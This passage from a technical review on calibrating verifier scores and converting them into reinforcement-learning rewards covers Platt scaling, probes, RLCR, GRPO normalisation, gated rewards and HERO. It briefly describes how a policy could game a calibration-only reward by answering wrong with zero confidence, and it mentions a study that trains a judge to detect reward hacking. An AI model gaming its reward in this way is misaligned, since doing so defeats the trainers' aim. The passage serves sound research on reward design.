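For the head, the slope a is so close to 1 that the correction is almost a pure shift in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.57. A score of 0.50 from the head becomes 0.36, which is also the share of correct answers in the fitting data. Scores from the option letters need both a shift and considerable compression.

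These changes affect training even though the order of the traces stays the same. Raw scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give undivided advantages of +0.37, +0.07 and −0.43. With the head's constants, they become +0.39, +0.01 and −0.40, so the middle trace gets almost no reinforcement. With the constants for the option letters, its advantage is slightly negative.

### How many labels, and how far a fit carries

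Fitting the correction's two parameters doesn't take many labels. In tests on fixed data, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge reached nearly its best quality with about 100. Its Brier score on answers from the five domains together was 0.184 with 100 labels and 0.179 with 1,600. Retraining the whole head on the 1,600 labels gave 0.178, so a more flexible correction would have added almost nothing. However, their training runs used the correction fitted on 1,024 labels, so only the fixed-data tests support using as few as 100.

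Whether a fit works outside its own domain depends on the verifier. The table shows the ECE before and after applying the constants fitted on mathematics, without new labels.

| Domain | Head, raw | Head, corrected | Letters, raw | Letters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
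| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

In all four domains, the correction helped the decision head and hurt the ordinary judge. A correction that mostly lowers scores does harm where they are already too low, as probably happened with the ordinary judge on instruction following. A trainer can't know in advance whether a correction fitted on another domain will help or hurt, so it needs checking against at least some labels from the new domain.

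Once those labels exist, the trainer may as well refit the constants. With 100 labelled programs, refitting reduced the head's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090 and was better in 19 of 20 random splits. With 100 labelled science answers, it reduced the ECE on science from 0.088 to 0.075. Difficulty matters as well as subject. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the constants from mathematics left the head's scores too high.

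### What a curve cannot change

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) change the distances between scores but not their order. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's test on ProcessBench, where judges estimate whether each step of a solution is correct, fitting the ordinary judge on 100 labelled solutions cut its ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 and its Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058. Its AUROC stayed at 0.940. The decision head ranked steps better, with an AUROC of 0.972, and had a Brier score of 0.051 without any labels.

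With 100 labels, the ECE of the overconfident preference-trained reward model also fell, from 0.455 to 0.073, but the model still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 71% of the time. If such a verifier scores a wrong trace above a correct one in the same group, the wrong trace gets the larger advantage, however well the trainer has fitted the curve. If a verifier's scores carry no information, the fitted slope *a* is near zero and Platt scaling produces the constant score described earlier, which is calibrated but useless as a reward.

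A correction curve also applies the same correction to every trace with the same raw score. Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on process reward models. These methods helped where scores were too high nearly everywhere, as they often were for solutions by the weak Llama-3.2-1B, but typically failed on the harder AIME problems. A score of 0.8 needed a different correction on a hard problem than on an easy one.

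### Reading more than the score

A probe avoids this limit by using the verifier's hidden state, which contains much more information than the final score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) has a judge write its reasoning and its verdict on a pair of responses, then trains a linear model on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right, using the Brier score as the loss. A middle layer of the judge worked best. The judge itself doesn't change, and the probe adds almost no computation. For a judge that accepts or rejects single traces, a rejection with a confidence of 0.8 would become a score of 0.2.

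With Llama 70B as the judge, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 on held-out questions about correctness. The judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.131, and agreement among ten sampled verdicts, which took ten times the compute, had an ECE of 0.208. On JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs from a different source, the ECE was 0.077 for the probe and 0.145 for stated confidence. However, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, with an AUROC of 0.58 for both. A probe can in principle improve the ranking of verdicts, but here it mainly improved calibration.

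On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe's confidence scores were too low. Its ECE was worse than that of stated confidence for all six main judges, and for one judge the probe's ECE was 0.190, compared with 0.007 for stated confidence. The probe also needs thousands of labelled verdicts and access to the judge's internals, and a trainer who later fine-tunes the judge may have to train a new probe.

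Park and colleagues go further and fine-tune part of the process reward model. They took 500 MATH questions, had the policy write eight traces for each, and ran eight continuations from every step to estimate its chance of success. For traces of ten steps, that is 320,000 continuations. They then replaced the model's single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true rate should fall below only one time in ten. For a quantile β, an output r and a measured success rate p̃, the loss is

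$$\beta \max(0,\, \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r - \tilde p)$$

At β = 0.1, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output down to the cautious estimate.

With the 50% quantile as the verifier's score, expected calibration error (ECE) for R1-Qwen-7B's solutions fell from 0.51 to 0.07 on AIME. The gains were smaller on MATH500, where the scores had been less inflated, and ECE for Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. Some of the AIME gains came from the verifier learning to give low scores almost everywhere. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but a version of ECE that weights every score bin equally fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, so the occasional high scores were still far off.

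The correction fixed the method for choosing how many attempts to make. With the cautious estimate, Llama-3.2-1B solved 46% of MATH500, up from 23% with the original scores. This was close to the 48% it solved with 64 attempts at every problem, and took only 64% as many attempts. Park and colleagues still ranked the finished solutions with the original scores. The method has a further drawback as a training reward, because the labels describe one policy's chance of finishing correctly and training keeps changing that policy.

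Separate outputs for each quantile can contradict one another, for instance by putting the 50% quantile above the 90% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this by using optimal transport to learn the whole rising function from quantile to success rate at once. On AIME, this cut ECE by 52% on average, compared with 25% for quantile regression. But the paper's quantile regression was a single linear layer on frozen hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method beats Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Ma and colleagues say that their correction inherits the ranking quality of the underlying reward model. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the correction worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B's MATH500 solutions from 0.143 to 0.216.

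### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model that writes its confidence as text can learn calibration by reinforcement learning, if the reward is highest for the honest number. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected reward, as a proper scoring rule requires.

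Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this to train a policy to rate its own answers. Their method, RLCR, has the policy write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Substituting the expected penalty gives an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². When confidence is honest (q = p), this equals p², which rises with p, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

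Without the correctness term y, the reward would measure only calibration, and the policy could get a perfect score by writing an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Log loss creates the same incentive even with the y term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded, as the Brier score is, to prevent this.

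In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. The baselines were ordinary binary rewards and a separate verifier, built from the same base model and trained with log loss on the binary-reward policy's answers.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
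|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward plus verifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, binary reward plus verifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the binary-reward policy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR policy had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. On mathematics, though, the separate verifier was equally well calibrated and clearly better at ranking. RLCR matched its ranking only after a warm-up on 500 written examples, which lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Calibration was also worse outside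 the training domain. On six other datasets, the policy trained on HotpotQA had a high ECE of 0.21, though the separate verifier's was 0.24.

### The same reward for a verifier

A verifier scores a trace it didn't write, so it can't raise its reward by making the answer wrong. The separate y term is now a constant, so the trainer can drop it and use 1 − (q − y)² as the reward. Log loss also becomes usable again if extreme scores are limited. Training labels can come from an answer key, but the trained verifier can work without one.

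However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the benefit. Suppose that the verifier can't tell a set of traces apart, that 70% of them are correct, and that half of its critiques of each trace give a score of 0.6 and half give 0.8. A score of 0.8 has an advantage of +0.06 on a correct trace and −0.14 on a wrong one. These balance on average (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14), as they should, because the two scores are equally far from 0.7. After the division, the advantages become +1 and −1, and the average advantage of a 0.8 score is +0.4, so training would keep pushing the score up toward 1. Dr. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it leaves out the division.

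This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues say that squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. They used a version of log loss instead, but the division affects it in the same way. Later in training, ratings bunched around 5 out of 10, and many critiques hit the length limit before they were finished. A middling score is reasonable when a verifier hasn't finished its check. Garg and colleagues doubled the length limit and removed the hardest problems.

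Little direct evidence shows that the Brier reward improves verifiers. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter judge to recognise reward hacking in transcripts. The judge's AUROC rose by about 0.018 on a source held out of training, a gain that was not statistically significant, and about a third of its responses still hit the length limit.

They also fine-tuned the same model to answer with a single "YES" or "NO" token, which amounts to minimising log loss. On sources left out of training, its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895 and its ECE fell slightly, from 0.213 to 0.192. But its Brier score worsened from 0.180 to 0.190, and its log loss rose from 0.55 to 1.37, because it gave some wrong answers with much higher confidence. A proper scoring rule makes honest scores optimal on the training data, but a trainer still has to test the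 verifier on new material.

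## Turning a score into a reward

Once a trainer has tested and corrected a verifier's scores, they still have to choose how those scores enter the update. There are at least six options:

| Reward | Rule for score s | s = 0.9 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | s | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled verdict | 1 with probability s, otherwise 0 | 1 in 90% of draws | 1 in 60% of draws | 1 in 10% of draws |
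| Log probability | ln s | −0.11 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Logit | ln(s / (1 − s)) | 2.20 | 0.41 | −2.20 |
| Gated score | s if the answer passes a hard check, otherwise 0 | 0.90 or 0 | 0.60 or 0 | 0.10 or 0 |

The log probability and the logit aren't soft rewards in the strict sense, because they can be outside the range 0 to 1. GRPO can still use them, because only the differences between rewards in a group matter.

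Trainers sometimes choose between a threshold and a sampled verdict without realizing it. In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues define the binary reward as a verdict sampled from the verifier's token probabilities. If the verifier instead always output its more likely token, the reward would be a threshold at 0.5, and every answer with a score of 0.6 would pass.

### One group of eight answers

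Suppose that the policy writes eight answers to a problem, of which only the first two are correct. The verifier scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average score is 0.375. A threshold at 0.5 passes three of the eight, so its average reward happens to be 0.375 too. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Score | Correct? | Probability | Threshold | True label |
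|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | +0.525 | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| 0.7 | Yes | +0.325 | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| 0.6 | No | +0.225 | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | No | −0.075 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | No | −0.175 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 (three answers) | No | −0.275 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

Both rewards reinforce the wrong answer scored 0.6, but the threshold does so almost three times as strongly. The soft reward also gives less to the correct answers, 0.85 in total compared with 1.25. Some of that difference is only scale, and a higher learning rate could make up for it. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect. The soft reward then gives the correct answers +1.78 and +1.10 and the wrong one +0.76, while the threshold gives all three answers +1.29.

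The soft reward also barely distinguishes the correct answer scored 0.7 from the wrong one scored 0.6, and changing the scale can't fix this. A threshold at 0.65 would have separated them and matched the true labels exactly. But the best threshold isn't known in advance, and it may differ between problems.

Using ln s as the reward mostly changes the effect of low scores. The wrong answer scored 0.3 now gets a positive advantage (+0.13) because the three scores of 0.1 pull the average down so far. A single extreme score can distort the advantages much more. If one of the 0.1 scores were 0.000001 instead, that answer's advantage would be −11.0 and all seven others would have positive advantages, including five wrong ones. The same change would lower the average of the plain probabilities by about 0.01.

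Trainers who use the logarithm therefore need to limit how low the reward can go. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), which rewards a small model when a larger model mistakes the small model's answers for its own, keeps probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999. That still allows rewards as low as −13.8. When only sampled verdicts are available, it samples ten and sets the reward to ln((m + 1)/12), where m is the number of favourable verdicts. The lowest possible reward is then −2.5.

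The logit magnifies differences between scores near 0 or 1. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 raises it by 1.12, about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75. The logit is therefore a risky choice for a verifier that scores most answers close to 0 or 1, where small differences may mean nothing.

### The average update and its noise

The case for using the probability itself rests on what happens over many updates. Let V be a sampled verdict, which is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. Its average is s. Its variance is

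$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = s(1-s)$$

The update for a group adds up, over its answers, the advantage times the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that answer more probable. If d_i is that direction for answer i, and bars are group averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)\,d_i\Big] = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,d_i$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the random verdicts, with the answers fixed. The left side is the average update from sampled verdicts, and the right side is the update from the scores. They are equal because the advantage only adds and subtracts rewards. The soft reward therefore pushes the policy in the same direction on average, without the randomness of the draws.

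Statisticians call this replacement of a random quantity with its average Rao–Blackwellisation. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its explicit use in training language models as just beginning. Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree method applies it to the policy's final answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar reduction in variance when the trainer compares each answer with the average of the others. Subtracting the average of the whole group, as GRPO does, differs from this only by a constant factor.

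In the group of eight, sampling a pass-or-fail verdict from each score s adds a variance of s(1 − s), which averages 0.15 per answer. The variance of the eight scores themselves is only 0.09, so a single round of sampled verdicts would contain more noise than information about which answers the verifier prefers. Using the scores directly helps much less when they are more extreme. At a score of 0.02, the sampling variance is about 0.02, and most of the scores that Su and colleagues examined were near one end of the scale.

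Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured the benefit of averaging in a noisy setting. Their models recommend films in response to requests on Reddit. The usual method rewards a list of titles by comparing it with one randomly chosen user's reply, and the choice of user accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. Averaging the advantages over all users who replied raised recall, the share of the users' suggestions that the model's list contains, by 0.93 percentage points. A model verifier's repeated scores for the same answer rarely vary as much as Reddit users' film suggestions, so averaging them seems likely to bring a smaller gain.

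None of this requires the score to be accurate. Calibration matters for whether the average update is also the one that the true labels would give. Let y be the true label and z everything about an answer that the verifier can make use of. In the ideal case,

$$s = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z]$$

so among answers that look the same to the verifier, the average label equals the score. The soft reward then replaces each label with its average over those answers. The average update stays the same provided that whatever the verifier misses is unrelated to the direction of the update.

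A score of 0.6 can be calibrated on average but too low for answers reached by careful algebra and too high for answers reached by guessing a pattern. In that case, neither the score nor sampled verdicts give the policy a reason to prefer algebra, whereas true labels would.

Even with an ideal score, a threshold changes the average update. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that are right 60% of the time, which is 0.4 too much on average, and 0 to answers that are right 30% of the time. The threshold is more accurate than a sampled verdict on individual answers. At a score of 0.6, it is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 48% for a sampled verdict. But the threshold's errors at a given score always go in the same direction, so they never average out.

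If the cut-off is 0.5, a threshold gives the same reward to a method that scores 0.6 and one that scores 0.9, so training doesn't push the policy towards the higher-scoring method. It does push the policy strongly to replace a method that scores 0.45 with one that scores 0.55. The threshold also ignores meaningless differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off, which helps a lot if the verifier's exact scores are unreliable.

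### What miscalibration changes

If the score is off by an error e, the update contains an extra term:

$$\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)\,d_i$$

An error in the score pushes the policy in the wrong direction unless all answers in the group share it. Suppose answers scored 0.6, like the third in the group of eight, are right only 30% of the time, while the other scores are accurate. With a corrected score of 0.3, the third answer would have an advantage of −0.04. The raw score gives it +0.225, so training reinforces an answer it should slightly discourage. Sampling the verdict wouldn't help, because sampled verdicts have the same error on average.

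Errors in the verifier's score affect a thresholded reward only when they cross the cut-off. If answers scored 0.9 were right only 75% of the time, they would still get a reward of 1. But if the verifier gives 0.6 instead of 0.3 and the cut-off lies between them, an error of 0.3 in the score changes the reward from 0 to 1. The trainer can reduce such mistakes by correcting the scores before applying the threshold, which amounts to moving the cut-off.

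The logarithm of a score s is most sensitive at low scores, where trainers know least about calibration. Lowering s from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces ln s by 2.3, as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1. A trainer would need thousands of labelled examples to tell whether answers with scores near 0.01 or below are right once in a hundred times or once in a thousand.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo much of the benefit of a soft reward. Suppose that all eight answers to an easy problem are correct and that the verifier scores four of them 0.97 and four 0.99. The average is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are

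$$\frac{0.97-0.98}{0.01} = -1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.99-0.98}{0.01} = +1$$

These advantages are the same as those in a group with four correct answers scored 1 and four wrong answers scored 0. Half of the correct answers are pushed down as strongly as wrong answers would be, perhaps because of their formatting. With a binary reward, all eight correct answers would get 1 and the policy wouldn't change.

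Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which reduces the advantages to −0.01 and +0.01. The policy still learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, but a hundred times more slowly.

If every response in a group gets the same score, dividing by the standard deviation means dividing zero by zero. Without that division, the advantages are simply zero. Su and colleagues set them to zero in this case. Li and colleagues add 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which prevents the error but still lets small score differences produce much larger advantages. If half of a group scored 0.9799 and the other half scored 0.9801, their advantages would be about −0.5 and +0.5.

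Binary rewards are much less vulnerable to this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that with the division, the size of the update for a group is proportional to the group's standard deviation. For binary rewards, the standard deviation measures how much the verdicts disagree. Li and colleagues show that in groups of eight with mixed binary rewards, the divisor varies by a factor of only 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If one list in a group contains a film that one of 40 users suggested, and no other list has a match, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested the film.

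Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts binary rewards, but more mildly. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that when the policy nearly always solves a problem, training uses only the rare groups that contain a mistake. Correct answers in those groups get more credit than they deserve, and the division rescales this bias without removing it.

It is less clear how often the division causes trouble in practice. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise, and argues that dividing magnifies the noise when the true values are close together. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a preference-trained model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

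In one run by Li and colleagues, training with averaged rewards and the division diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally on averaged rewards when they also controlled the length of the lists, and the division helped. They conclude that the extreme amplification is a worst case.

A compromise is to divide every group by the same number, such as the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. If that is 0.3, the eight correct answers get advantages of −0.03 and +0.03, while problems whose scores differ substantially keep their larger advantages. Su and colleagues normalise over the batch this way. The argument about average updates still holds almost exactly, because a single group has little effect on the divisor.

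### The policy that each reward favours

The choice between s and ln s also affects where training would end up if it ran to completion. Many trainers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The objective for one problem is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]$$

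Here a is an answer with its reasoning, r(a) is its reward, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives

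$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. The best policy therefore takes the starting policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the two rewards, this means

$$r = s:\;\; \pi^* \propto \pi_0\, e^{s/\beta} \qquad\qquad r = \ln s:\;\; \pi^* \propto \pi_0\, s^{1/\beta}$$

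With log s as the reward and β = 1, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ × s. If s is the probability that an answer is correct, by Bayes' rule this is the starting policy conditioned on the answer being correct. It keeps the starting policy's variety and reduces each answer's weight in proportion to its chance of being wrong. Using s itself as the reward has no such interpretation for any β.

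Suppose that the starting policy chooses equally often between an answer scored 0.9 and an answer scored 0.6. At the optimum, it would choose the better one this often:

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 57% | 95% |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Log probability | 60% | 98% |
| Logit | 86% | Over 99.9% |

Rewarding a sampled verdict gives the same optimum as rewarding the probability, because the reward affects the objective only through its average. The difference between using s and ln s as the reward is small here, but much larger for low scores. With β = 0.1, using the plain probability favours an answer scored 0.1 over one scored 0.001 by a factor of 2.7, while using the logarithm favours it by a factor of 10²⁰. With the logarithm, an answer scored exactly 0 gets zero probability.

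Using the logarithm of the score as the reward can also change which method earns the higher average. Suppose that one method always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 half of the time and 0.2 the other half. If the scores are calibrated, the uneven method gives more correct answers, 55% compared with 50%, and it earns the higher average reward when the reward is the plain probability. With the logarithm, the steady method earns more, averaging −0.69 against −0.86, because low scores are penalised so heavily. The probability therefore suits a trainer who only wants as many correct answers as possible. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* justifies the logarithm by noting that the average of ln s can't exceed the logarithm of the average score, so maximising it maximises a lower bound. But a lower bound can rise while the average score falls, as it would here if the policy switched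 to the steady method. The logarithm still did best in that paper's own short pilot, so the ideal endpoint isn't the only thing that matters when choosing a reward.

Few runs get near this endpoint. Su and colleagues set β to 0.01, and *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* sets it to 0.003. With the plain probability and a β of 0.003, the optimal policy would favour the answer scored 0.9 over the one scored 0.6 by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so training stops long before the penalty balances the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. A divisor of 0.01 multiplies the differences between rewards by a hundred, which has roughly the same effect as making β a hundred times smaller for that problem.

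### Paying for answers that failed a hard check

Many trainers have both a hard check, such as a comparison with an answer key, and a softer score from a model. Adding the two is the simplest way to combine them, but it can reward failure. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the example of a model that writes small Python tools, each with a description of how to call it. If the description names a function that doesn't exist in the code, the tool is useless and the hard check gives it 0. But if a judge gives the otherwise tidy code 0.4, and that score has a weight of 0.5, the total reward is still 0.2.

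GRPO compares answers only within a group, so even a small reward for a failed tool can have a large effect. If eight tools all fail and the judge gives 0.4 to one and 0 to the rest, that tool has an advantage of +0.175. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to +2.65, the same as for the only correct answer in a group of eight with binary rewards. Tam and colleagues call this a gradient leak.

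Tam and colleagues' own run isn't a clean example of the leak, because the system stopped tools that failed the first structural check before the judge could score them. The share of tools failing that check jumped from 2.6% to 23.9% in one step. They think this happened because the judge had encouraged a style with many helper functions, which made it easier for the description to name the wrong one. The arithmetic of the leak still holds for any system that adds the two rewards without such a stop.

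The remedy is to gate the soft score, so that an answer receives it only if it passes the hard check. Suppose only the first two answers in the group of eight match the answer key. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the others get 0, so the advantages are +0.7 and +0.5 for the first two and −0.2 for the rest. Training no longer reinforces the wrong answer that scored 0.6. However, a correct answer with a soft score of 0.1 gets almost no reward. To avoid this, a trainer can give passing answers a reward of 0.9 + 0.1s, where s is the soft score, which keeps their rewards between 0.9 and 1. With either formula, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

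Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tie the soft score to a measured benefit instead. Their policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model, which doesn't change during training, uses it to produce the final answer. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where v is 1 if the final answer passes, q is a reward model's score for the quality of the reasoning, and u is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. They estimate u from three attempts with the reasoning and three without it. If two attempts succeed with the reasoning and one succeeds without it, u is 0.33, and reasoning of quality 0.8 earns an extra 0.13. Without u, the same reasoning would earn an extra 0.4 even if it had been useless. A failed answer can still earn something under this formula, but only if its reasoning helped in the other attempts. If the reasoning does harm,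 u is negative, and a higher quality score makes the reward lower. Han and colleagues found that adding q without u was slightly worse than using the hard check alone.

### HERO: a soft score between fixed bounds

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) developed HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement* to combine two verifiers with opposite weaknesses, a rule-based checker and a reward model. HERO uses the reward model's score only to rank answers that received the same pass-or-fail verdict from the checker. On 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check, the best of three rule-based checkers accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low threshold rejected only 8% of the correct answers but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

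HERO begins by splitting a group of answers into those that pass the rule-based check and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$t = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here m is an answer's score, m_min and m_max are the lowest and highest scores in its set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

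$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha t & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1 - \gamma + 2\gamma t & \text{if the answer passes} \end{cases}$$

The constants α and γ limit how far the reward model can move an answer from 0 or 1. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for the others. With 0.05, the group of eight gets these rewards:

| Score | Rule-based check | t | Reward | Advantage |
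|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pass | 1 | 1.05 | +0.82 |
| 0.7 | Pass | 0 | 0.95 | +0.72 |
| 0.6 | Fail | 1 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 0.3 | Fail | 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | Fail | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 (three answers) | Fail | 0 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

Every passing answer gets a reward at least 0.9 higher than every failing one, whatever scores the reward model gives. A plain weighted average of the pass-or-fail check and the reward model's score guarantees that passing answers rank higher only if the score lies between 0 and 1 and the check has more than half the weight. Scores from preference-trained reward models like the one in HERO have no fixed scale, so averaging wouldn't guarantee the order for them.

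The rescaling preserves the scores' relative positions but not their level. This suits a reward model whose scores have an arbitrary level, but it discards any calibration the scores had. Two passing answers with scores of 0.97 and 0.99 get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, as do two with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. In a mixed group this has little effect, because the gap between passing and failing is much larger. But if all eight answers pass, and four score 0.97 and four 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small gap into advantages of −1 and +1. HERO therefore limits the effect of a bad soft score relative to the hard verdict, but not when every answer in the group has the same verdict.

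It also can't do much about the rule-based checker's false negatives. A correct answer that the checker rejects gets at most 0.05, even if the reward model ranks it above all the others. If other answers in the group pass, training will usually discourage the rejected one.

HERO's other step gives some problems more weight than others. Let D be the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for one problem, and D̄ its running average over training. The weight is

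$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(D - \bar D)}}$$

and HERO multiplies all rewards for that problem by w. With the values in the main text (a minimum of 0.5, a maximum of 2 and k = 5), a problem with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A problem whose spread is one point above average gets 1.99, and one whose spread is a point below gets 0.51. The appendix gives a wider range, from 0.4 to 3, and k = 6.

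Tao and colleagues intend this to shift effort from trivial problems to difficult ones. But D measures how much the reward model's scores differ, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. The scores may also differ widely because the reward model is erratic on that kind of problem, in which case the weight amplifies its mistakes.

The weight has an effect only without the division by the standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards in a group by 2 doubles both their distances from the average and their standard deviation, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages as before. Tao and colleagues report better results with the weight, but if their version of GRPO includes the division, that improvement must be due to chance.

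## What experiments show about soft and binary rewards

In theory, a soft reward is better than a binary one when the verifier's probabilities are accurate, but the theory doesn't predict how much the policy gains. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train the same policy several times with each reward, using the same verifier and changing only whether the trainer keeps the probability or reduces it to a pass or a fail. Most published experiments also change the verifier, and few include repeated runs.

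### One verifier, two forms of reward

Su and colleagues came closest to this test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 examination questions from many subjects and tested it on 6,000 others. The rewards came either from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or from a 7-billion-parameter verifier they had trained on that model's verdicts. Both verifiers had access to the reference answers.

Su and colleagues also varied the training algorithm. REINFORCE makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. RLOO compares each reward with the average for the other answers to the same question, and REINFORCE++ is a version of REINFORCE modified for more stable training. In the published version of the paper, they added GRPO and left out the multi-subject results for REINFORCE++. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The untrained policy scored 15.0%.

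| Algorithm | Rules, binary | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.0 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

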